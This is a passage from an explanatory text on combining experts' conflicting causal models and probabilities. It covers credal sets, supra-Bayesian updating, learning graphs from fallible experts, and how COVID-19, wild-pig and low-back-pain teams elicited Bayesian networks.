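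Software can suggest which variables match but can't confirm that they do. *Counterfactual Causal Inference in Natural Language with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a system that extracts a causal graph from each of several documents and groups variables that a language model represents in similar ways. According to the paper, it is hard to tell whether two variables can be merged, and later evidence can easily refute the merged graph, because a single text gives only one observation of each variable. When two variables are merely analogous, the system can keep them separate and give them a common ancestor. An agency that can still reach its experts would do better to ask each of them how they would measure conflict, and to use separate variables if their answers differ.

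## Can rival models be kept apart instead of pooled?

An agency whose experts' models don't fit together can keep all of them and reason with the whole collection. It then represents its belief by a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. For Ana and Ben, the simplest credal set contains just her distribution and his. The agency reports that the probability of drought with conflict is either 0.25, called the lower probability, or 0.48, called the upper probability.

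Drought and conflict are independent in each member of the set, so the set preserves the independence judgment that Ana and Ben share. An agency that recorded only a range of probabilities for each event would lose this judgment. If it knew only that the probability of drought is between 0.5 and 0.8 and that of conflict is between 0.5 and 0.6, the probability of both could be anything from 0 to 0.6.

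The agency should also keep the experts' graphs, so that it can report what each model predicts about an intervention.

### Whether to include the mixtures

Many people who use credal sets require them to be convex, meaning that a set with two distributions also contains every weighted average of them. For Ana and Ben, this adds the equal average, which gives drought with conflict a probability of 0.365 and makes the two events dependent. The events are also dependent in every other mixture that gives both experts some weight. A convex set that includes both experts' distributions therefore can't keep the events independent in every member.

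The philosopher Isaac Levi defends convexity as part of a theory of how people should change their minds. Suppose Ana is considering changing her probability of drought from 0.5 to Ben's 0.8. If she must always have exactly one probability, she has to switch directly to a view that looks wrong by her current one. Levi argues in *Indeterminate Probability and Change of View* that she can defend such a change without begging the question only if her probabilities may be indeterminate. She first retreats to a set of probabilities that rules out neither view, and then looks for evidence. Levi thinks the set should include mixtures of the two views because they are possible ways of resolving the conflict, and someone who has suspended judgment shouldn't exclude those in advance.

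*Some Problems for Convex Bayesians*, by Kyburg and Pittarelli, gives several arguments against convexity. In one, the owner of a die knows that its maker biased it either towards 1 at the expense of 2 or the other way round, by the same amount. An equal mixture of the two possibilities gives a fair die, which the owner knows she doesn't have.

Another argument concerns bets. Someone thinks that two tosses of a coin are independent and that the chance of heads is between 0.1 and 0.5. If she bets according to the equal mixture of the two extremes, she gives two heads a probability of 0.13, and heads followed by tails 0.17. She will therefore pay $13 for a ticket worth $100 if both tosses land heads, and sell for $25.50 a ticket worth $150 if heads is followed by tails. If the true chance of heads is p, her expected loss in dollars is

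150p − 250p² − 12.5.

Her expected loss is zero when p is 0.1 or 0.5 and positive in between, with a maximum of $10 at 0.3. She should therefore expect to lose money under almost every hypothesis she considers possible, even though her probabilities are coherent.

The loss depends on p possibly lying between 0.1 and 0.5. If she were certain that p was one of those two values, no bet that was fair under the mixture could have a negative expectation at both, because its expectation under the mixture is the average of its expectations at the two values. The argument therefore doesn't apply to an agency that thinks either Ana or Ben is exactly right.

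Whether the mixtures belong in the set depends partly on what its members represent. If each member is a candidate description of the world, the mixtures should be left out, because neither expert thinks that drought and conflict are connected. But someone unsure which expert is right would hold one of the mixtures as their own belief, so the mixtures belong if the set is meant to contain states of belief that the agency might reasonably adopt.

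### What independence means for a set

For a single distribution, saying that news of a drought doesn't change the probability of conflict is equivalent to saying that the probability of both is the product of the two. *Independence Concepts for Convex Sets of Probabilities* shows that these two ideas are related but no longer equivalent for convex sets. Several definitions of independence are therefore in use:

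- **Independence in every member:** each distribution in the set makes the two events independent.
- **Strong independence:** usage varies, but on a common definition the set is built from products and includes every combination of a permitted distribution for one variable with a permitted distribution for the other. Many writers then add the mixtures.
- **Epistemic irrelevance:** learning whether one event happened leaves the other's lower and upper probabilities unchanged.
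- **Epistemic independence:** each event is epistemically irrelevant to the other.

The set containing only Ana's and Ben's models passes the first test. It also passes the last two, because the probability of conflict stays between 0.5 and 0.6 whether or not there is a drought, and the probability of drought stays between 0.5 and 0.8 whether or not there is conflict. But the set isn't strongly independent, because it leaves out the two combinations in which one expert is right about drought and the other about conflict. Adding these combinations, which give probabilities of 0.30 and 0.40 that drought and conflict both occur, makes the set strongly independent.

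If the agency adds the mixtures of Ana's and Ben's distributions instead, the events are no longer independent in every distribution in the set, but they are still epistemically independent. For example, news of a drought raises the equal mixture's probability of conflict from 0.55 to about 0.56, but the range for the whole set stays at 0.5 to 0.6.

Irrelevance can also hold in only one direction. Suppose the agency allows any distribution in which the probability of drought is between 0.5 and 0.8, and the probability of conflict is between 0.5 and 0.6 whether or not there is a drought. Drought is then irrelevant to conflict, but conflict is relevant to drought, because learning that there is conflict widens the range for drought to between about 0.45 and 0.83.

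Elkin and Wheeler use strong independence to explain when experts should give up a shared judgment. They hold that resolving a disagreement should preserve any judgment of irrelevance that all the peers share, unless the peers change their minds on learning that they disagree. In their example of such a change, two people know that two urns have the same contents, 99 balls of one colour and one of another. One person thinks most are red, and the other thinks most are white. Each at first considers a draw from the first urn irrelevant to the second, because each is sure what both urns contain. Once they learn they disagree, both should treat the first draw as strong evidence about the second urn.

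Elkin and Wheeler contrast this with two meteorologists who disagree about a biased coin and about tomorrow's rain, but still think the two are unrelated. A set containing just the two people's distributions has the same form in both cases, so it can't express the difference. The agency has to add the other combinations for the coin and the rain, and leave them out for the urns.

### Which pooling conditions a set can meet

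Stewart and Ojea Quintana, in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling with Imprecise Probabilities*, adapt the usual conditions on pooling to rules that return a set. They prove that the set of all mixtures of the experts' distributions meets the following conditions together:

- event-wise independence, and with it the marginalization property
- zero preservation
- unanimity
- external Bayesianity, so that pooling and updating on shared evidence can come in either order
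- preservation of irrelevance, in the sense that if every expert thinks one event independent of another, learning the second leaves the range for the first unchanged.

Genest's theorem on pooling and updating implies that no rule that returns a single distribution can do this unless it is dictatorial. The linear pool fails external Bayesianity because updating changes the experts' weights. The change in weights does no harm if the agency keeps a set of distributions. After news of a drought, for example, the equal mixture of Ana and Ben becomes a mixture with a weight of about 0.615 on Ben, and that mixture is also in the set the agency gets by updating the experts first.

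The set of all mixtures still includes distributions that lose the experts' shared independence judgments. Stewart and Ojea Quintana point out that a set containing only the experts' own distributions keeps these judgments and meets all the other conditions. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorems, which assume that the group must end up with one distribution.

Keeping everyone's opinions naturally preserves whatever they have in common, so the result is less of an achievement than the list of conditions suggests. Stewart and Ojea Quintana accept that in one sense their method doesn't aggregate opinions. They reply that a group starting a joint inquiry needs common ground, and that an average isn't common ground because it may be a view nobody held.

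Their method does fail one condition, which requires the group to get the same result whether one expert updates on some evidence before pooling or the whole group updates afterwards. If only Ana learns that there is a drought, the set contains her probability of 1 for a drought and Ben's of 0.8, whereas if the group learns it, both are 1. Stewart and Ojea Quintana consider this a merit, because what only Ana knows isn't yet common ground. In a later paper, *Learning and Pooling, Pooling and Learning*, they show that pooling by convex sets also commutes with some other kinds of updating, including imaging, which moves the probability of each state to the nearest state in which a supposition is true.

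Elkin and Wheeler argue that a disagreement gives each peer a positive reason to adopt the set. Suppose a ticket pays a dollar if there is conflict, and Ana would buy it for at most 50 cents and Ben for at most 60. Ana's lower limit is a sign to Ben that he may be overpaying, so he should lower his own to 50 cents. By the same reasoning, Ana should refuse to sell for less than 60. But Ben's offer is equally a sign that Ana's limit is too low, and both could respond by meeting in the middle. The argument works best for people who worry more about losing money than about missing a bargain.

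Elkin and Pettigrew, in their 2025 survey, treat imprecise probabilities as a third approach to pooling alongside linear and multiplicative rules.

### Sets inside a network

A credal network is a DAG whose tables contain sets of probabilities instead of single numbers. In its simplest form, it represents every Bayesian network that one can build by choosing a permitted value for each entry. The independencies it implies depend on the definition used. In *Separation Properties of Sets of Probability Measures*, Cozman shows that some independencies normally read from a graph can fail if one combines epistemic independence with the ordinary Markov condition. He proposes a stronger Markov condition that restores them.

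Putting ranges in each table can discard information. In an earlier example, one expert gave conflict a probability of 0.9 and famine given conflict 0.1, while the other gave 0.1 and 0.9, so both put famine at 0.09. A credal network that allows 0.1 to 0.9 in both tables puts famine anywhere from 0.01 to 0.81. If the agency keeps the two Bayesian networks whole, each gives 0.09. It should use the wider range only if it thinks one expert may be right about conflict and the other about its effects.

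Sets of probabilities can also help when experts disagree about which possibilities to consider. Ojea Quintana proposes in *Radical Pooling and Imprecise Probabilities* that such a group suspend judgment about the possibilities and adopt a framework broad enough to include everyone's, with a set of probabilities over it. The agency that had never observed food prices and migration together was in a similar position. Its range of 0.30 to 0.50 for both being high came from the set of all joint distributions that fitted its two studies.

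### Choosing an action

An agency with several distributions can't simply choose the action with the highest expected value, because that action may differ from one distribution to another. Suppose it can afford one of three projects. Wells would feed 80 villages in a drought and none otherwise. A new seed variety would feed 130 villages if the rains are good and none in a drought. A grain store would feed 60 villages in either case.

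| Expected number of villages fed | Ana | Ben | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wells | 40 | 64 | 52 |
| Seed | 65 | 26 | 45.5 |
| Grain store | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Levi's rule, E-admissibility, permits an action if it is best according to at least one member of the set. If the set contains only Ana's and Ben's models, the rule permits the seed and the wells but not the grain store. Adding the mixtures makes the grain store permissible too.

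Maximality, which Peter Walley proposed, forbids an action only if some other action is better according to every member. Here it permits all three actions, with or without the mixtures. Maximin chooses the action with the highest worst-case expectation, which here is the grain store. Adding the mixtures does not change the result under either rule, because an average of the experts' expectations always lies within their range. The dispute over convexity therefore matters only for certain decision rules, as Stewart and Ojea Quintana note.

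Kyburg and Pittarelli object that adding the mixtures can make an agency needlessly indecisive by permitting actions that none of the original members recommends. Here, though, the grain store is a sensible compromise. Ana thinks it feeds only 5 fewer villages than the best project, and Ben thinks only 4 fewer. It is also the best choice under a rule of Leonard Savage's that Kyburg and Pittarelli themselves appeal to, which minimises the largest such shortfall for any member of the group. This example supports Levi's view that a group should keep compromises open.

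When a rule permits several actions, the agency can use a second rule to choose between them, as Levi does. For instance, it could take the permitted action with the best worst case. It would then build wells if the mixtures were left out and the grain store if they were included.

Maximin usually gives a single answer, but it can be too cautious. If the store could feed only 41 villages, maximin would still prefer it to the wells, although that choice gains one village by Ana's estimate and loses 23 by Ben's. An agency that finds this unreasonable is already giving some weight to each expert's chance of being right.

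### When learning widens the range

New evidence sometimes makes a credal set less precise, an effect called dilation. Suppose one expert gives conflict a probability of 0.2 and another gives it 0.8. An official tosses a fair coin, and someone who knows how it landed and whether conflict will occur reports only "match" (heads with conflict, or tails with peace) or "no match". Before the report, both models give heads a probability of 0.5. After "match", heads is as likely as conflict, so its probability becomes 0.2 in the first model and 0.8 in the second. After "no match", the figures are 0.8 and 0.2. The agency therefore knows in advance that either report will replace a precise probability of 0.5 with a range from 0.2 to 0.8.

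Free information can leave the agency worse off even when each expert updates correctly. The experts disagree about the coin only because the report has tied it to a question on which they already disagreed. Before the report, an agency using maximin might pay 45 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar on heads, but refuse the same ticket afterwards, whichever report it received. It can avoid this reversal by choosing a plan before it hears the report. Buying the ticket whatever the report turns out to be has an expected gain of 5 cents in both models.

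Keeping a shared independence also gives some protection against dilation. If two events are independent in every member of the set, learning about one doesn't change any member's probability for the other, so the range can't widen. Ana and Ben's range for drought stays at 0.5 to 0.8 whether the news is of conflict or peace. It widened in the earlier case because the agency had allowed distributions in which the two events were dependent.

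### Ranges that are too wide to use

Adding an expert can never narrow the range of probabilities, and a single extreme opinion can make the range nearly useless. Robert Nau objected in 2002 that a larger group of experts should at least sometimes give a more precise answer, and that sets of probabilities don't allow for trusting some experts more than others. Stewart and Ojea Quintana reply that larger groups naturally have less common ground, and that a group should reduce its uncertainty by gathering evidence, not by averaging. The philosopher Martin Peterson objects to combining experts' opinions into a single probability because the result is likely to be more precise than is warranted. An official who hears only "0.365" can't tell that one expert said 0.25 and the other 0.48. Elkin, writing about the precautionary principle, replies that a rule based on imprecise probabilities avoids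 Peterson's objection.

Gathering evidence doesn't always narrow the range of probabilities. In the earlier example, one expert says a bent coin lands heads 40% of the time, the other says 80%, and both regard the tosses as independent. Neither expert's probability for the next toss changes as results come in, so the range is still 0.4 to 0.8 even after a thousand heads in a row. Including mixtures of the two distributions doesn't narrow it either, because the originals remain in the set at either end of the range.

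Updating narrows the range only if the experts' models let them learn from the tosses, for instance because each expert is unsure of the coin's exact bias. Otherwise the agency must discard a model when its predictions fail badly enough, or give the models weights that change with the evidence.

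## What changes if the experts' models are treated as evidence?

If the agency treats its experts' statements as data, Bayes' rule tells it how to weight their models and how to change the weights as evidence comes in. A supra-Bayesian is a decision maker who works this way. She starts with her own prior and updates it on what the experts tell her:

Pr(ω | reports) ∝ Pr(reports | ω) × Pr(ω).

Here ω can be a state of the world or a causal graph. The likelihood, Pr(reports | ω), is her probability that the experts would say what they said if ω were true.

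Suppose an analyst starts at even odds on whether there is an arrow from conflict to famine, and assumes each expert is right 80% of the time. Two experts say yes and one says no. If their errors are independent, the probability of these reports is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 if the arrow exists and 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032 if it doesn't. The reports are four times as likely if the arrow exists, so her probability that it exists rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

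But if the two who say yes are only repeating the same article, they count as one report. The likelihood is then 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 whether or not the arrow exists, so her probability stays at 0.5. A majority vote would accept the arrow whether or not the two reports were independent.

### From Winkler to partial likelihoods

In *The Consensus of Subjective Probability Distributions* (1968), Robert Winkler described a decision maker who knows little about a quantity, consults several experts and must combine their distributions. Peter Morris developed a Bayesian answer in the 1970s. According to *Learning from Experts* (2008), he pointed out that an expert sees his probability as a reflection of what he knows, while the decision maker sees it as a piece of information. She therefore has to judge how closely his statements follow the facts. In *Combining Expert Judgments* (1977), Morris showed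 that a decision maker with one calibrated expert on a continuous quantity should multiply the expert's distribution by her own prior and rescale the result. Dennis Lindley, Simon French and Winkler later modelled several experts' opinions with a multivariate normal distribution, which let them include correlations between the experts.

The full likelihood is hard to specify, because it requires a joint distribution over everything the experts might say. Genest and Schervish (1985), in *Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating*, asked what she can conclude from less. Suppose her prior for famine is p, and she has specified only the average probability she expects each expert to report. If she also imposes a consistency condition, her posterior must have the form

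λ₀p + λ₁q₁ + … + λₙqₙ,

where q₁ to qₙ are the reports. This is a linear pool that includes her own prior. The reason is that her posterior must equal her prior on average, before she knows what the experts will say. Since she has specified only the average report, the formula has to satisfy this for every distribution of reports with that average, and only a linear formula does.

Suppose she puts the probability of famine at 0.3, expects an expert's reports to average 0.3, and gives him a weight of one half. If he reports 0.7, she moves halfway there, to 0.5. If she instead thinks he is an alarmist whose reports average 0.5, the same report exceeds her expectation by only 0.2, so she moves to 0.4.

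Genest and Schervish also derive a product formula for experts whose reports are independent given that there is a famine, and also given that there isn't. Suppose three such experts each report 0.7, and any one report alone would have moved her probability from 0.3 to 0.5. Each report multiplies her odds by 7/3, so all three raise her probability to about 0.84, which is higher than any expert's.

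Mike West and others extended this theory from single events to whole forecasts. Economists now use the extended theory, called Bayesian predictive synthesis, to predict inflation and GDP. The decision maker imagines drawing one value from each expert's distribution, decides what she would predict given those values, and averages her predictions over all possible draws. The formula multiplies the experts' distributions, but *Multivariate Bayesian Predictive Synthesis in Macroeconomic Forecasting* (2017) stresses that she need not treat the experts as independent, because her rule for turning the drawn values into a prediction can allow for their dependence. *On the Proofs of the Predictive Synthesis Formula* (2024) finds that the early papers don't prove the formula now in use, and gives two proofs.

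### Why no preservation axiom is needed

The supra-Bayesian doesn't have to satisfy the usual conditions on pooling rules, because she is forming her own opinion rather than finding a compromise. For example, she breaks unanimity when three experts all report 0.7 and she concludes 0.84. This is reasonable if each expert has separate evidence.

She also needs no rule that preserves shared independence judgments, because she accepts them only to the extent that her own model and the experts' reports support them. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that rainfall and conflict are causally linked, and three experts all say they aren't. If each expert is right four times in five and their errors are independent, her probability of a link falls to 0.7%. If all three learned this from the same textbook, her probability falls only to about 10%. If her own research has convinced her that there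 is a link, she may keep that belief despite their reports. Even if she accepts that there is no causal link, a drought may change her probability of conflict, as it did with Ana and Ben.

### Learning a graph from several fallible experts

Richardson and Domingos (2003), in *Learning with Knowledge from Multiple Experts*, applied this approach to whole graphs. Matthew Richardson's thesis gives a longer account, *Learning and Inference in Collective Knowledge Bases* (2004). The posterior for a graph G is

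Pr(G | reports, data) ∝ Pr(G) × Pr(reports | G) × Pr(data | G).

Each expert says whether there is an arrow between each pair of variables and which way it points. The model assigns fixed probabilities to an expert missing a real arrow, reversing it, or adding a false one, and assumes that experts err independently. Graphs with cycles have a prior probability of zero. If an expert reports a cycle, the answers still count as evidence about each arrow in it.

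In Richardson's standard simulation, an expert reports a real arrow correctly 50% of the time, misses it 40% of the time and reverses it 10% of the time. The expert invents an arrow between only 5% of unconnected pairs. The prior probability of an arrow in a given direction is also 5%. If three of ten experts draw a particular arrow and the other seven leave the pair unconnected, the probability that the arrow is real is about 51%, ignoring the ban on cycles. If four draw it and six leave the pair unconnected, the probability is about 98%. A majority vote would reject the arrow in both cases because it doesn't take into account that these experts miss arrows far more often than they invent them.

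Richardson tested the method on four standard networks of 27 to 56 variables, using 100 cases of data to estimate the probabilities. One simulated expert closed 47% to 57% of the gap in accuracy between an empty graph and the true graph, and ten closed 93% to 98%. However, these experts made errors independently of one another and of exactly the kind the model assumes.

Richardson then asked nine computer users to list the direct causes of each variable in a 76-variable network for diagnosing printer faults. Their combined graph gave better predictions than the average individual's graph or a logarithmic pool of models fitted to each person's graph. This advantage largely disappeared when an algorithm could also revise the graphs using the data. To imitate more knowledgeable experts, he let the volunteers study the true network and then answer again, so that part of the test is weak evidence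 about the mistakes real specialists make.

*Exploiting Experts' Knowledge for Structure Learning of Bayesian Networks* (Amirkhani, Rahmati and colleagues, 2016) gives each expert their own rates for finding real arrows, reversing them and recognising absent ones. Seven radiologists filled in a table of possible arrows among 16 variables related to breast cancer, leaving blanks where they had no opinion. One found only 17% of the real arrows but correctly rejected 93% of the absent ones. Another found 91% but rejected only 56%. At these rates, the first radiologist is about 4.9 times as likely to report a particular arrow when it is real as when the two variables are unconnected, compared with 4.1 times for the second. An arrow reported by the first radiologist is therefore slightly stronger evidence, even though that radiologist missed most of the real ones, and a single weight for each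 expert would hide this.

An agency rarely knows such rates. One of the paper's methods estimates them by guessing the graph from the experts' answers, grading each expert against that guess, and repeating until the grades stop changing. Another averages over all the rates the experts might have. The table gives the average number of missing, extra or wrongly directed arrows for the radiologists, and for ten simulated experts on Alarm, a 46-arrow network for monitoring intensive-care patients.

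| Method | Alarm, weak experts | Alarm, good experts | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data alone | 30.2 | 30.2 | 8.8 |
| Majority vote without data | 184.8 | 56.0 | 32.0 |
| Data, with experts assumed infallible | 98.6 | 23.3 | 23.2 |
| Data, with one accuracy for everyone | 31.5 | 18.6 | 7.1 |
| Data, with each expert's accuracy estimated | 35.1 | 12.7 | 20.3 |
| Data, averaging over possible accuracies | 27.8 | 13.8 | 7.3 |

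Assuming that weak experts are infallible is much worse than ignoring them. Estimating each expert's accuracy works well when the experts are good, but it did badly with the radiologists. The two methods that helped with the radiologists improved only slightly on the data alone, and Amirkhani and colleagues supplied both with the radiologists' true average accuracy, which no real agency would know. The data also came from the same network that was used as the correct answer.

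Later work uses similar likelihoods. *Expert-Aided Causal Discovery of Ancestral Graphs* (2023) lets experts report a hidden common cause as well as an arrow, and can treat an expert's reliability as uncertain. *Causal Discovery with Language Models as Imperfect Experts* (2023) applies the approach to a language model, and uses the rule that the graph can't contain cycles to identify answers that are probably wrong. In *Incorporating Expert Knowledge into Bayesian Causal Discovery* (2025), an algorithm chooses which questions to ask a simulated expert who is right 90% of the time, and learns the graph better than with random questions. Tests on real experts are still scarce. *A survey of Bayesian Network structure learning* (2021) lists the lack of real data sets with expert-validated causal graphs among the field's main open problems.

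### Averaging effects instead of arrows

The supra-Bayesian usually ends up with probabilities for many graphs. In Bayesian model averaging, she calculates a prediction from each graph and averages the predictions, weighted by the graphs' posterior probabilities. This avoids the circle produced by Hana, Igor and Julia's vote.

Suppose she is unsure only about the three arrows in that circle, Y → F, F → C and C → Y. She initially considers the seven combinations without a circle equally likely, and again takes each expert to be right four times in five about each arrow, with independent errors. Two of the three experts include each arrow, which makes it four times as likely to be present as absent before she rules out the circle. The relative weights are 1 for the graph with none of the arrows, 4 for each graph with one, and 16 for each graph with two. They add up to 61, so Hana's, Igor's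 and Julia's graphs each have a probability of 16/61, or about 0.26.

Each arrow has a total probability of 36/61, or 0.59. If she kept every arrow that is more likely than not, the arrows would form a circle again.

The arrow probabilities are also a poor guide to interventions. A guaranteed normal harvest would reduce conflict only if Hana's graph is right, which has a probability of 0.26. Multiplying the probabilities of Y → F and F → C, which are 0.59 each, would give 0.35. This is too high because the ban on cycles makes the two arrows less likely to appear together than if they were independent. If the guarantee would cut the risk of conflict by 20 percentage points in Hana's graph and not at all in the others, the average reduction is about 5 points. The decision maker should also look at each graph's prediction, since an average near zero may mean that a policy helps in one graph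 and does harm in another.

Averaging over every graph is feasible only for small models. There are 543 possible DAGs on four variables and nearly four million on six. Richardson calls full averaging ideal but computationally infeasible, so he uses the most probable graph his method can find. A compromise is to average over a sample of the more probable graphs. Observational data can't distinguish between graphs that imply the same independencies, so their relative weights depend on the prior and on what the experts say.

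### Experts who share their sources

Dependence among experts is the hardest part of the likelihood to specify. *Forecast combinations* (2022) describes some dependence among forecasters as extremely likely and warns that it can seriously affect the combined distribution.

In the earlier example, the probability of the arrow was 0.8 if errors were independent and 0.5 if two experts were repeating one source. If she initially thinks there is a 50% chance that they share a source, the probability of the arrow is 0.6. This is below the midpoint of 0.65 because the two experts' agreement raises the chance that they share a source to two thirds.

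For numerical estimates, she can describe the dependence with a correlation. If the experts' errors are normally distributed and equally large, and any two have correlation ρ, then n experts are worth

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten experts are worth about 1.8, and no number of experts is worth more than two. At the extreme, as *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) notes, many exact replicas of an expert are no more accurate than one.

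Richardson's model and Amirkhani and colleagues' model both assume that experts err independently once the true graph is fixed. Richardson admits that this oversimplifies real experts, but suggests that it may work better than a realistic model whose parameters are hard to estimate. The assumption is risky when an agency grades its experts by their agreement with one another, because those who repeat a shared mistake will look accurate. The agency can ask each expert where a claim comes from, then recalculate, counting all the experts who cite the same study as one. If its decision stays the same, it doesn't need to know exactly how correlated the experts' errors are.

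### Whose prior?

A committee may have no single decision maker whose prior it can use. Pennock and Wellman note that the supra-Bayesian can be a real person, inside or outside the group, or a fictitious one, but someone still has to choose that person or invent a prior. The result depends on that choice. If the experts' reports are four times as likely when an arrow exists as when it doesn't, they raise a sceptic's probability for the arrow from 0.2 to 0.5, and a believer's from 0.8 to 0.94.

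The committee can publish the ratio of four to one and let readers apply it to their own priors. This works only if readers accept the committee's view of the experts' reliability and their priors don't already reflect the same experts' opinions. Pooling also requires such judgments, because someone has to choose the weights. Pennock and Wellman observe that even choosing not to correct for an expert's bias may distort what he really believes.

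### When none of the models is right

Bayes' rule compares only the models that the decision maker considers possible. Suppose a famine follows good rains, a good harvest and peace. One expert's model gave famine a 1% probability under these conditions, and another's gave it 0.1%. If the decision maker considers only these two models, her odds on the first over the second will rise tenfold, although both predicted badly.

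Richardson spreads the prior over every graph on the named variables, so she can reach a graph that no expert drew. She can also correct for the experts' shared errors. Perälä, Vanhatalo and Chrysafi (2020), in *Calibrating Expert Assessments Using Hierarchical Gaussian Process Models*, estimate experts' biases and let them vary with the true value of the quantity. But neither method adds a variable that everyone has left out.

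She can keep some probability for "something else". Suppose she gives this 10% and divides the other 90% among models that all gave the famine a 1% chance. If famines have followed such conditions in 20% of comparable regions, she might use 20% as the chance of famine under "something else". The probability of "something else" then rises to about 69% after the famine. The 20% is partly guesswork, since nobody can derive a prediction from a model that nobody has described. She also can't use "something else" to predict what an intervention would do, so she should look for the missing cause, perhaps a ban on food imports, before relying on any of the experts' models to choose a policy.

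## How do environmental and medical teams build one network from several experts?

Teams that need a working Bayesian network often have their experts build one graph together instead of using formal rules to combine separate graphs. They choose the variables, agree on the arrows, fill in the probability tables and then test the result. Experts can disagree at any of these stages.

In *Modeling COVID-19 disease processes by remote elicitation of causal Bayesian networks*, Mascaro, Wu and colleagues (2023) describe in detail how they built causal graphs of what COVID-19 does inside a patient's body. When they began in early 2020, no large sets of patient data were public and the medical literature was full of conflicting reports, so they relied on experts. In seven online workshops and 15 follow-up meetings, 35 specialists gave 126 hours of their time. Most worked in Australia, which had few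 cases, so they had time to take part, but many had little experience of treating the disease. Their main task was to interpret what others had published.

In *Modelling seasonal habitat suitability for wide-ranging species*, a panel of 18 experts built a preliminary network to predict where invasive wild pigs could live in northern Australia.

### Choosing and defining the variables

The COVID-19 team first surveyed experts' opinions, using up to 100 questions. Experts often felt that their answers depended on details the questions left out, so the team dropped the surveys and sent out background material instead. Conversation worked better because experts could rename, merge or split variables as they talked.

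Sometimes the experts' terms overlapped. They used both "V/Q mismatch", in which air and blood don't reach the same parts of the lungs, and "shunt", an extreme form in which blood passes through parts that get no fresh air. Shunt is by definition a kind of mismatch, so an arrow between the two isn't an ordinary causal claim and may mislead someone who uses the graph to predict the effects of an intervention. Mascaro and colleagues kept both variables anyway, because the experts consistently distinguished them and doctors treat them differently.

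The wild-pig panel linked each measurable variable to maps or satellite data, which helps prevent misunderstandings like the one over what counts as conflict in the famine models. Experts may still disagree about whether a map is a good measure of what pigs need, but they can see what they disagree about.

Other teams count opinions before discussing them. *A Bayesian Network Decision Support Tool for Low Back Pain* (Hill, Joyner and colleagues, 2021) proposes a network to predict how patients will respond to treatment. Each clinician sorts possible variables into risk factors, signs and symptoms, and "judgement factors", such as the type of back pain, and ranks them by importance. A variable enters a category if more than 80% of the clinicians put it there. The researchers expect to take about 50 of the highest-ranked variables to a workshop, where the clinicians discuss the disputed ones,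 then sort and rank again. A pilot with three clinicians from the research team showed that even widely used clinical terms needed careful definitions.

### Agreeing on the arrows

For each workshop, the COVID-19 team drafted a graph from the literature, which 7 to 12 experts then criticised and extended. A modeller usually took one variable at a time and asked for its direct causes and effects. If someone added a variable between two others, the modeller also asked whether it replaced the existing arrow between them.

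Mascaro and colleagues report that the experts largely agreed on what was established, except about the immune system. The team dealt with disputes and uncertainties in different ways.

| Question | What the team did |
|---|---|
| How does the virus reach the lower airways? | Drew three possible routes, and noted that the experts thought the usual route for respiratory viruses less likely than the other two |
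| How does the immune system respond? | Postponed a separate immune model and used one variable for the overall response |
| Does infection of the nervous system explain why some patients with too little oxygen don't feel breathless? | Left the connection out until there was more evidence |
| Which way should an arrow point when two variables affect each other? | Drew one direction, choosing the earliest, quickest or strongest influence that created no cycle |

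A graph with all three routes into the airways allows for every explanation. Leaving out the connection to the nervous system makes the graph simpler but rules out one of them. Whether the graph includes a weakly supported arrow could therefore depend on the team's judgement.

Some of Mascaro and colleagues' working models represented different experts' views, but the team published only one version of each of its two graphs. They say the remaining differences weren't deep enough to need rival versions, and that some were only about how much each route mattered. They describe several disputed features alongside the graphs, so readers can see which parts might change.

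Hill and colleagues propose a more explicit rule. Each clinician scores every possible arrow from 0, for no relationship, to 3, for a large effect that always occurs. If the scores are close together, the researchers take the median as final. Otherwise, the clinicians discuss the arrow and score it again. The network keeps only the strongest relationships. Arrows can run only from risk factors to judgement factors, and from those to signs and symptoms, so the network can't contain a cycle. But a clinician who thinks that a symptom makes the underlying condition worse can't record this.

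Suppose three of seven clinicians score an arrow 3 and the other four score it 0. The median is 0, but the scores are far apart, so the clinicians discuss them. If nobody changes their score, the median stays 0 and the network has no arrow, even though three clinicians think the effect is large and always present. Only the score sheets would show the disagreement.

A website called BARD gives one person, the facilitator, more control over the group's network. Nicholson, Korb and colleagues (2020, *BARD*) based it on the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see one another's answers, then revise their own. Each member of a BARD group must share a first attempt at the variables, arrows or tables before seeing anyone else's. The members then discuss their drafts under pseudonyms, and the facilitator makes a group version by merging several drafts or adopting one person's. The facilitator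 encourages the members to settle their disagreements but has the final say.

BARD can also select the individual network that members rate highest. Like the rule that adopts the expert's graph closest to the majority's, this avoids circles but may discard good arrows from the other members' networks.

### Filling the tables

Teams have better-developed methods for disagreements about probabilities. Drury, Barons and Smith (2025), in *Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation*, describe three:

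- **Delphi** uses anonymous rounds of answers and feedback, and averages whatever differences remain.
- **SHELF**, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, uses a facilitator to guide the experts towards a consensus, which they can adjust until they all accept it.
- **IDEA** asks for private estimates, has the experts discuss them, and then averages their privately revised answers.

These methods reduce some biases but not the number of questions. To fill in a variable's table, an expert must give, for each combination of the parents' states, one fewer probability than the variable has states. With five parents and three states for every variable, each expert must give 3⁵ × 2 = 486 probabilities for a single table.

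The COVID-19 team put off this work. During the discussions it used rough numbers to check that the arrows made sense, and it planned to estimate proper ones from patient databases. The wild-pig panel sought consensus through discussion on every step except the tables, which it filled in using software that requires estimates for only selected combinations.

Hill and colleagues plan to remove outlying answers before they fit a formula to the rest. This protects the network from an expert who misread the question, but it also discards the answer of an expert who knows something the others don't. The researchers could ask an expert to explain an outlying answer before they remove it.

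### Shortcuts for large tables

Most ways of shortening a table assume that each cause acts the same way regardless of what the other causes are doing, which is called independence of causal influences. The causes themselves need not be independent of each other.

Noisy-OR applies this idea to yes-or-no variables. Each cause that is present has its own chance of producing the effect, and the effect is absent only if every cause fails to produce it. Suppose drought alone leads to famine 10% of the time, and so does conflict alone. With both, noisy-OR gives

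1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19.

With ten causes, experts give ten probabilities instead of 1,024, or eleven if the effect can also occur without any of them.

But an expert might put the risk with both causes at 80%. A country at peace can import food during a drought, and a country at war can live on a good harvest, but a country facing both war and drought can do neither. Noisy-OR can't represent this kind of interaction between causes.

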